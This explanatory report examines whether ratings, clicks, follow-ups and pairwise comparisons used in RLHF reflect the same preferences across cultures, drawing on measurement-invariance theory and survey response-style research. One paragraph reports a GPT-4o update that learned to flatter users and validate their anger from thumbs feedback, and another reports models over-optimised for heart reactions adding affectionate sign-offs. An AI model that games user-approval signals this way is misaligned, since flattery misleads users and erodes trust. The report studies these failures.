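# Do the behavioral signals used to infer human preferences mean the same thing across cultures?

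## How assistants learn preferences from what people do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn part of their behavior from evidence about what people like. Developers cannot directly observe what a person wants, so they infer it from *preference signals*, which are recorded behaviors such as ratings, edits and follow-up messages. What the person actually wants, or how satisfied they actually are, is the *latent preference*. The person's *response function* is the rule that turns a given degree of satisfaction into a click, a complaint or silence. Response functions may differ between people and between cultures, and if they do, the same click can mean different things depending on who makes it.

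Suppose two people ask an assistant the same question, get the same poor answer and feel equally let down. One clicks thumbs-down and writes that the answer is wrong. The other thanks the assistant and closes the window. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model infer each user's satisfaction from their latest message. They then converted its judgments into scores from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Under their instructions, the complaint would get a 1 and the thanks a 4, even though both people have the same underlying preference.

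Other systems would record the pair differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team treated a thumbs-down as a sign of a poor answer, and another message from the user within ten minutes as a sign of a satisfying one. The user who gives a thumbs-down and stays to argue therefore produces one sign of a poor answer and several signs of satisfying ones.

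### From judgments to a trained model

The standard method for turning such records into behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write two or more answers to the same prompt. People judge which answer is better. The developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would favor that answer. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

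The link between a person's choice and the reward model's number is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance that A wins depends only on how far its score is above B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's choice, so a confident wrong prediction is penalized far more than a less confident one.

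Two properties of the formula matter for comparisons across cultures. First, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a judge's generosity cancels out if it applies equally to both answers. It doesn't cancel out in a thumbs-up on a single answer, because there is no second score to subtract. Second, strong but opposite preferences can produce the same scores as indifference. If half the judges choose A nine times in ten and the other half choose B nine times in ten, each answer wins half the time in the pooled data, and a reward model with no information about the judges fits a score difference of zero.

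Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company tries to reward. It also describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Users in small live tests had seemed to like the model. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The episode shows how quickly a misread signal can reach a product, although it had nothing to do with culture.

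### The signals and their usual readings

| Signal | What developers usually take it to mean | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | The chosen answer is better | Mostly paid raters, sometimes users |
| Thumbs and heart reactions | Thumbs-up or heart: satisfied; thumbs-down: something went wrong | Ordinary users |
| Follow-up message | Thanks: satisfied; complaint or correction: dissatisfied | Ordinary users |
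| Accepted suggestion, or an edit that stays in place | The user wanted it | Ordinary users |
| Response to a refusal | Complaint: the refusal was a mistake, unless the request was harmful | Ordinary users; paid raters also label mistaken refusals |
| Engagement, such as writing again or coming back | The product satisfies | Ordinary users |
| Conversation length | Interest in social chat, difficulty in task work | Ordinary users |

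Assistants still learn preferences mainly from paid raters who compare answers. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as the primary reward because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They kept two of the five user signals they tried, whether the user wrote again and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples.

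Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, argued in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for learning from ordinary users, because paid raters follow a rulebook and may not want what users want. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would draw a heart reaction, which only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The most aggressive version of the assistant raised the rate of hearts by 28% in a live test, but over-optimizing for hearts also taught models to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The correlation with retention was pooled over all users, so it cannot establish that hearts track satisfaction equally well in every group.

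Follow-up messages are far more plentiful than clicks, though most don't judge the answer. In a sample of 10,000 from WildChat, Peng and colleagues classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, divide the negative ones into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. Researchers tend to take thanks at face value. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which codes people's messages to ChatGPT, describes thanks as often marking the end of a successful exchange. A method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the content of the follow-up. It compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its own answer with and without the follow-up in its context, and uses the difference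 as the learning signal. If a disappointed user says only "thank you", the message contains nothing such a method could use to correct the model.

Accepted suggestions feed directly into training at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab feature proposes the programmer's next change, and the programmer presses a key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

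$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by speaking up only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Now take two groups who find a suggestion equally useful, where one accepts it 30% of the time and the other 20%, because its members tend to read the suggestion and then type the code themselves. A model that could tell the groups apart, say from the language of the comments in the code, would help the first and go silent for the second. For Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report whether its edits persist in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. The company can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours.

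Complaints about refusals are hard to interpret, because users also complain when the assistant was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels in a data set of about 186,000. Without that step, their smaller reward model's accuracy on test items where refusing was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users praised models for going along with improper requests.

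Nie and colleagues measured engagement from users' aggregate behavior. Breadth was the average share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, and depth was the average amount of activity among active users. They treated a rise in either as success. Conversation length is harder to interpret. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found that conversations with negative sentiment ran to about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. The extra turns were a sign that developers were struggling. Nam and colleagues also caution that personality and stress affect how much sentiment a user expresses, which implies that response functions vary even within one company.

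### Different wants or different ways of showing them

Suppose users in one country give blunt answers fewer thumbs-up than users in another. They may like bluntness less, which would be a *value difference*, meaning that the groups behave differently because they want different things. Or they may like blunt answers just as much but click thumbs-up less often for all answers. That would be an *expression difference*, meaning that the groups want the same thing but have different response functions. The click counts alone are compatible with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two.

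Differences in values and differences in how people express their preferences call for different remedies. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that genuine value differences may call for personalization, in which models serve different people differently. Where people with the same preference respond differently to the same question, they want developers to repair the question. If a developer personalizes on a difference in expression, habitually polite users will get more of the answers they politely disliked. Statistically adjusting away a value difference erases the evidence that a group wanted something else.

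In practice, it can be hard to tell whether raters differ in what they prefer or in how they interpret the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. They count this as a measurement flaw. Yet they also say that people weigh the trade-offs within "helpfulness" according to their values, so a rater who reads the word as "supportive" may well want more support too. Asking the same rater again will not separate the two explanations, because someone can apply a private reading of a word consistently. Separating them requires comparing groups under conditions that let an analyst hold the latent preference fixed.

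### What studies mean by culture

Studies that compare cultures group people in several ways. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate records for data sets of safety ratings that gave both the raters' demographics and some geographic or cultural background, and found eight. These recorded country of birth, residence, longest residence or nationality, but none recorded which culture raters identified with. Where a data set offers a choice, Saakyan and colleagues prefer birth or longest residence to current residence, since a recent migrant may not have taken on local norms. They trust nationality less than birth because people with several passports may report the one that earns the best pay on crowd-work platforms. Chat logs often hold little more than a region and a language, and language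 is only a loose guide to culture because English and Spanish are each spoken in dozens of countries.

A more ambitious approach groups countries by what their people say they value. The World Values Survey has polled national samples on religion, family, politics and trust for decades, and the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from *traditional* values, which stress religion and deference to authority, to *secular-rational* ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which put economic and physical security first, to *self-expression* values, which stress tolerance, trust and taking part in public life. Researchers compute a country's position from ten indicators. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) lists happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing and the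 importance of God among them. It averages the answers by country, puts them on a common scale and extracts the two weighted combinations along which countries differ most. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) standardizes each respondent's answers before averaging them.

Countries that are close together on the map form *cultural zones*, which reflect history, religion and economic development as well as survey answers. Countries in the same zone can be geographically far apart. The Latin America zone, for example, includes the Philippines. According to Saakyan and colleagues, the two axes explain over 70% of the variance in survey responses between countries. That figure doesn't measure how much people within a country differ.

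Researchers have long disputed whether a country is a good stand-in for a culture. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the argument. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defended nations as cultural units with a stronger influence than demographic groups or shared religion. Wightman and colleagues also compared the answers of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents with those of ten language models. Country of residence alone explained about as much of the variation in agreement between person and model as 15 social and demographic variables combined, and using both explained substantially more than either did alone. This suggests that country is informative in studies of preference signals, but that a study using only country will miss a good deal,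 such as differences between a graduate and a manual worker in the same city.

The map also has the same problem this report examines. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, who warned that the survey's value scales can't be used to meaningfully compare countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Some of the distance between two zones may therefore reflect differences in how people answer surveys rather than in their values. A researcher who groups raters by zone to look for differences in expression may have built a few of those differences into the groups.

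## What must hold for a signal to mean the same thing in two groups

Psychologists who give the same questionnaire in several countries face the same problem, and they have a name for the property that makes the answers comparable. *Measurement invariance* holds when people with the same latent preference give the same distribution of responses whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. Write $x$ for the recorded response, $u$ for the latent preference and $g$ for the group. Invariance then requires

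$$F(x \mid u, g) = F(x \mid u)$$

where $F$ is the probability of a response at or below $x$. If an analyst already knew how satisfied a user was, learning the user's country would not improve a prediction of the user's rating. The definition leaves groups free to differ in how satisfied they are. Users in one country can like an assistant less, and rate it lower, as long as equally satisfied users in both countries rate it alike.

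### The factor model and its levels

To test the definition, researchers usually assume a *factor model*, in which each response is a straight-line function of the latent preference plus noise:

$$x_i = \alpha_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,u + \varepsilon_i$$

The subscript $i$ marks the item, such as a survey question or a star rating. The *intercept* $\alpha$ is the expected response from someone with average satisfaction, which is a latent preference of zero here. The *loading* $\lambda$ is how much the response changes when satisfaction rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as mood or a slip of the finger.

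Suppose users rate answers from 0 to 100. One group has an intercept of 60 and a loading of 10, and the other has an intercept of 70 and a loading of 5. Users of average satisfaction give 60 in the first group and 70 in the second. Very satisfied users, two units above average, give 80 in both. Very dissatisfied users, two units below average, give 40 in the first group and 60 in the second. An analyst who looked only at very satisfied users would miss the difference between the groups.

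*Differential item functioning* is a failure of invariance in a single item. It is uniform when only the intercepts differ, so the gap in responses between equally satisfied people from the two groups is the same at every level of satisfaction. It is non-uniform when the gap changes with the level of satisfaction, as it does here because the loadings differ too.

Researchers test for invariance in stages, and each stage permits more comparisons.

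| Level | What must be equal across groups | What an analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent preferences | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within groups, such as how much each group prefers a new version to the old one |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average satisfaction in the two groups |
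| Strict | The variance of the noise as well | Whole distributions, such as the share of very low ratings |

Configural invariance would fail if a thumbs-up reflected satisfaction in one group and mainly good manners in the other, and rescaling could not fix this. At the later stages, the analyst fits the model twice, first letting the parameters differ between groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the second fit is clearly worse, the analyst rejects invariance. Survey scales often fail these later stages.

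A measure can fail the test even when both groups read the question the same way. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a group whose average lies near the end of a scale has little room to vary, which lowers its correlations and loadings. They prefer to check whether a measure correlates as expected with other national differences. Their critics replied that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. The same problem with scale ends probably affects preference signals, because if a group gives nearly every answer five stars, its ratings vary little.

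### Which differences cancel

When one person compares answers A and B, the factor model gives

$$x_A - x_B = \lambda_g (u_A - u_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

The intercept has dropped out, which is why a judge's generosity cancels. The loading is still there.

Differences in intercept matter again when a developer pools ratings from different people. Suppose two groups like A and B equally, but one rates everything ten points higher. If the higher-rating group supplies 80% of A's ratings and 20% of B's, A's average will be six points higher than B's. This could easily happen if a company released version A first in the higher-rating group's countries.

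If members of a group hesitate to reject an apologetic answer, whatever they think of it, the group has a separate intercept for apologetic answers. That intercept still affects the result even when a single person compares the answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a model by Ferrara and colleagues that allows for something similar by giving each evaluator a bias parameter that distorts the quality of items according to their category.

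*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured differences in scale use in PRISM, a public data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It gave each of 1,394 raters a slope and an offset linking a shared reward model's score to the rater's own score. This cut the typical error in predicting unseen ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, and most of the improvement came from the offsets. Accuracy at predicting which answer a rater scored higher stayed at 68.3%, because an offset and a positive slope cannot reorder one person's scores.

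Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including region, explained the slopes and offsets. Only a link between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. This is evidence against large regional differences in scale use in PRISM, though narrower cultural groups might still differ. The slopes are harder to interpret because they measure how closely a rater's scores follow a reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. A rater could have a flat slope because they avoid extreme scores or because they prefer different answers.

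### A worked example with thumbs-down clicks

A thumbs-down has no scale to stretch, so a shifted intercept takes the form of a different threshold for clicking. Suppose satisfaction has a standard normal distribution in two groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Members of the first group click thumbs-down whenever their satisfaction falls below −1. Members of the second wait until it falls below −2. The rates are

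$$\Phi(-1) = 15.9\% \qquad \Phi(-2) = 2.3\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The first group complains seven times as often about a product that both groups like equally. A developer who assumed that everyone clicks at −1 would conclude that the second group's average satisfaction was a full standard deviation higher.

Tracking changes within each group doesn't reliably show which group an update affected more. Suppose an update lowers everybody's satisfaction by half a standard deviation. Thumbs-down clicks rise from 15.9% to 30.9% in the first group and from 2.3% to 6.7% in the second. Measured in percentage points, the update seems to have hurt the first group more than three times as much. Measured as a ratio, it seems to have hurt the second group more, because its complaints almost tripled while the first group's almost doubled. An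 analyst who knew that satisfaction was normally distributed with the same spread in both groups could convert each rate into a distance from the threshold and recover the same drop of half a standard deviation, but raw click counts don't reveal the shape or spread of satisfaction.

### A worked example with comparisons

In a choice between two answers, the loading becomes a measure of how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. Call it $\beta_g$ and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

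$$P_g(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_g (u_A-u_B)}}$$

When $\beta$ is high, people nearly always pick the answer they like better, and when it is near zero, they pick almost at random. Tiredness, haste or reading in a second language could plausibly lower $\beta$.

Suppose two groups are the same size. Members of the first value A one unit more than B, and members of the second value B one unit more than A, so the average preference between the two is zero. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

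| | Preference for A over B | Consistency | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | +1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second group | −1 | 0.5 | 37.8% |
| Pooled | 0 on average | | 62.9% |

A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives A a lead of about 0.53 points, even though the two groups have no preference on average. If both groups had a consistency of 1, the pooled share would be 50% and A would have no lead. With the consistencies in the table, A would still lead slightly even if the first group supplied only a quarter of the comparisons.

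Consistency and strength of preference enter the formula only as a product, so these comparisons cannot distinguish a difference in one from a difference in the other. A group with a preference of 1 and a consistency of 2 makes the same choices as a group with a preference of 2 and a consistency of 1. The two groups in the earlier example may therefore be equally consistent, with the first caring four times as much. In that case, A is better on average, and the reward model is right to favor it.

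Some methods assume an answer to this question. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* reviews models that estimate a separate competence for each rater. If such a model had one reward for everybody and a separate reliability for each rater, it would treat members of the second group in the example as unreliable, because it would have no other way to account for people who want the opposite. It would therefore misclassify a value difference as an expression difference.

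Rater consistency also affects results in real data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's harmfulness classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent raters are more common in some cultures than in others, removing them also reduces those cultures' influence on the results.

### What pooled comparisons compute

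Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its input leaves out things that affect people's judgments. They call these missing factors *hidden context*, which includes the rater's identity and the momentary noise in a choice. A rater's culture and response function are also hidden context unless the developer records them and gives them to the model.

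They proved that standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule, if the data contain unlimited comparisons and every pair appears equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the available answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of pooled judgments that favor $a$ over $b$. Borda count in effect replaces how much each person likes an answer with the answer's rank among the alternatives before averaging. It therefore gives little extra weight to people who care a great deal.

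Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of satisfaction from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain ten. Showing it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

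Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that training ranks answers by average satisfaction if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, and the noise has a reasonably ordinary shape. This guarantee does not hold if the noise depends on the kind of answer. They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

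*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a numerical example that resembles the one above. Two equally common types of user value three answers as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average, but with ordinary Bradley-Terry choices, training ranks the first answer above it. If everyone becomes half as consistent, the second answer moves ahead, although nobody's values have changed. The ranking also depends on how often each answer is sampled. In a variant where the third answer starts out rare, raising its share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

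In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the best average satisfaction that any assistant could provide with what a trained one provides in the worst case. For RLHF, the ratio grows at least in proportion to $\beta$. Under the usual constraint that keeps the trained assistant close to the original model, the ratio can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs. These worst-case results don't show how large the loss is in practice.

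Better data help to a degree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater takes rankings of three or more answers, and that pairwise choices are not enough. Shirali and colleagues found that knowing which comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction. But their model assumes that every type of user turns preferences into choices by the same rule, so it allows for differences in what people value but not in how they express it.

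Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context without labels. Their reward models predict a spread of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained on the helpfulness judgments alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness judgments alone, and 53% when it was trained on the mixture. A developer could take a low figure as a warning that something is missing, but could not tell from it whether raters wanted different things or expressed themselves differently.

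### Behavior as a choice among options

Ratings and comparisons are only two of the signals that developers use. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way of interpreting all of them, from pairwise choices to switching off a robot. They treat any behavior as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody spells out. Each option corresponds to something the machine might do, and people are more likely to choose options that correspond to better outcomes:

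$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $c$ is the one the person chose, and $r$ is the reward, or how much the person values an outcome. The function $\psi$, called the grounding, links each option to an outcome, and $\beta$ is again consistency. When the options are two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When someone turns off a robot, the options are pressing the off button or leaving it alone, and pressing it suggests that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

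Cultures could differ in any of these parts even if their members value outcomes in the same way. The second worked example comes from differences in $\beta$. Differences in the set of options are harder to notice. If a user would never consider complaining to an assistant, the developer learns nothing from the absence of a complaint, but a model that includes complaining among the options will count silence as mild approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who is wrong about unstated options may infer the wrong reward.

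The grounding can differ too. Studies that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people reward and punish robots based on how well the robots perform relative to expectations. The formula then treats a thumbs-up as a choice between the answer the user got and the answer the user expected. With $\beta = 1$, a user who receives an answer worth 1 gives a thumbs-up 73% of the time if they expected an answer worth 0, and 27% of the time if they expected one worth 2. Groups with different experience of technology could therefore have different thresholds for giving a thumbs-up even if they are equally polite.

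### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from habits

The formula works only if the developer already knows roughly how people turn wants into behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be learned without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which captures what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits, so it corresponds to the response function. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi = p(R)$.

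For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behavior regardless of the reward. In the earlier example, the user who gets a poor answer, says thank you and leaves may have wanted to do exactly that and acted rationally. The user may also have wanted the opposite and acted against every wish, or have wanted nothing at all and said thank you out of habit. These three accounts fit the behavior as well as the sensible one, in which a polite person hides disappointment.

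Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person's behavior perfectly, so more data would not help. They argue that preferring simple explanations would not help either, because the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Those accounts need little more than a description of the behavior itself, while a realistic account has to specify each bias and its strength. Reversing both the wants and the planner in an account also gives another account of about the same complexity. The argument depends on describing accounts in a "reasonable" programming language, a term they admit has no settled definition.

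Despite this result, people infer what others want all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as sensible behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. These assumptions may also vary between cultures, which makes comparing them difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. The meaning of a thank-you might likewise differ between cultures, even if it seems obvious to a developer.

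### How much a wrong assumption costs

Every developer has to assume some response function, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how far errors in it carry over to the learned reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They first showed that, for some tasks, they could construct a person whose behavior differed from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward was badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's behavior has to differ from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

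Their second result gives a guarantee under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed behavior $\tilde\pi$ is from the true behavior $\pi^*$. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which is roughly that raising the value of an option never makes someone who already prefers it switch away. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the upper bound on the expected squared error.

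Hong and colleagues checked this in simulated navigation tasks and a game about landing a spacecraft. In one test, they built a model of human play from the attempts of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the human one. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tested a cruder mistake, also in simulation, which was to assume that irrational people were noisy but otherwise rational. This assumption harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a simulated person went for a nearby reward because they could see only a few steps ahead, and the inference method wrongly attributed the choice to a preference.

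None of these experiments compared cultures. If the guarantee carries over to chat assistants, it is weakest for the groups whose behavior differs most from the assumed response function. For a developer who modeled everyone on American users, those would be the groups that respond least like Americans. The guarantee also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the human model were right, so it does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

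### Why one rating cannot be tested

An analyst with several items can check whether one behaves differently from the rest, but a single thumbs-up or star rating has no other items to be compared with. In *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, Padgett (2026) identifies four parameters of the measurement model that could differ between groups: the loading, the average of the latent variable, its variance and the variance of the noise. A single scored item supplies only an average and a spread for each group, which is too little to estimate all four.

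A thumbs-down supplies even less, because each group yields only one number, its click rate. In the first worked example, the second group clicked 2.3% of the time because its threshold was −2. The same rate would appear if its members clicked at −1 but were one standard deviation more satisfied on average, or if they clicked at −1 and had the same average satisfaction but varied only half as much. More data would make the estimate of the rate more precise but couldn't distinguish between these three explanations.

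Star ratings give an analyst more numbers, because the users who chose each of the five options can be counted. These counts are enough to estimate a group's average and spread if the boundaries between the stars lie in the same places for everyone, which is in doubt. Padgett's method starts by assuming that countries are alike and flags those that still stand out. On a single question about happiness, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey stood out across a wide range of settings. Padgett writes that Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers, and that one item cannot distinguish the two. In India, either the answers separated happy people from unhappy people less sharply or people varied more in how they answered. Padgett recommends using several items whenever possible.

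Several items can still miss an important kind of bias. Suppose courtesy raises the intercept of every item in proportion to its loading, by $\lambda_i k$. Then

$$(\alpha_i + \lambda_i k) + \lambda_i u = \alpha_i + \lambda_i (u + k)$$

The right side describes a group with unchanged intercepts whose members are all $k$ units more satisfied. The data would pass a test of scalar invariance, and the courteous group would appear happier with the product.

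An analyst can separate differences in satisfaction from differences in the threshold for clicking thumbs-down by using an *anchor*, an item or second measure known to mean the same in both groups, to calibrate the other signals. Suppose a developer had good outside evidence that a certain answer left both groups equally satisfied, with the same average and spread. If that answer drew thumbs-down from 15.9% of one group and 2.3% of the other, the developer could place their thresholds at one and two standard deviations below that average. A later answer that drew 30.9% and 6.7% would then count as equally disappointing to both groups, provided the thresholds and spreads had stayed the same. The evidence that the anchor means the same in both groups must come from something other than the clicks.

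## Survey research on how people use rating scales

Survey researchers have studied response functions for decades. When they asked the same questions in many countries, they found that some respondents favor certain parts of a scale whatever the question is about, a habit they call a *response style*. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight response styles in *Response Styles in Survey Research*. Three recur throughout the cross-cultural work: *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree; *extreme responding*, a tendency to choose the end points; and *midpoint responding*, a tendency to choose the middle.

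### How researchers measure a response style

Researchers identify response styles from patterns across many questions, because someone who chooses "strongly agree" on a single question may just agree strongly. To measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, they can include both statements and their opposites. For example, a questionnaire with a six-point scale might include one statement that people can change their most basic qualities and another that they can't. Someone with a definite view might answer 5 to one and 2 to the other, which averages 3.5, the middle of the scale. Someone who answers 5 to both averages 5, which a consistent opinion about human nature can't explain.

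Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, measured extreme responding as the share of each respondent's answers that were end points, and measured midpoint responding in the same way. On this measure, a person with strong opinions on every question would get the same score as a person who just likes end points. Researchers usually guard against this by using questions on unrelated topics, since few people feel strongly about all of them. In the three survey years with enough questions, Villar repeated the analysis with the ten questions whose answers were least correlated and got similar results.

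Response styles are fairly stable. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which people kept their styles over one year and their acquiescence over four years. Styles distort correlations as well as averages. In one study they describe, concern about health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, for no obvious reason. After the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. Similarly, if raters scored AI answers separately for accuracy and tone, those who like high numbers could make the two qualities seem related.

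### How much countries differ

Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* summarizes a 2006 mail survey in 26 countries. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Of all 26 countries, respondents in Japan agreed least often and chose the midpoint most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favored the middle of the scale and avoided the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did the opposite. Ethnic Chinese respondents born in Malaysia generally fell between Malays and respondents in China, so national averages can hide differences between groups in the same country.

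Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) studied groups within countries more systematically in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. They analyzed questionnaires from 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. Local researchers had defined the groups by region, ethnicity, religion or status, depending on which seemed most important there. Participants used six-point scales to rate how far they agreed with 19 statements and how similar they were to the people in 21 short portraits, such as one of a person who likes to think up new ideas. Smith and colleagues measured acquiescence by a person's average answer and extreme responding by how often the person chose an end point of the scale.

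| Group | Average answer, statements | Average answer, portraits | End points, out of 19 statements | End points, out of 21 portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, mainland | 3.50 | 3.55 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Thailand | 3.51 | 4.40 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Uganda, Baganda | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| UK, urban | 3.46 | 3.85 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Lebanon, Muslims | 3.53 | 4.28 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Peru, urban | 3.86 | 4.13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
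| Peru, rural | 4.01 | 3.91 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
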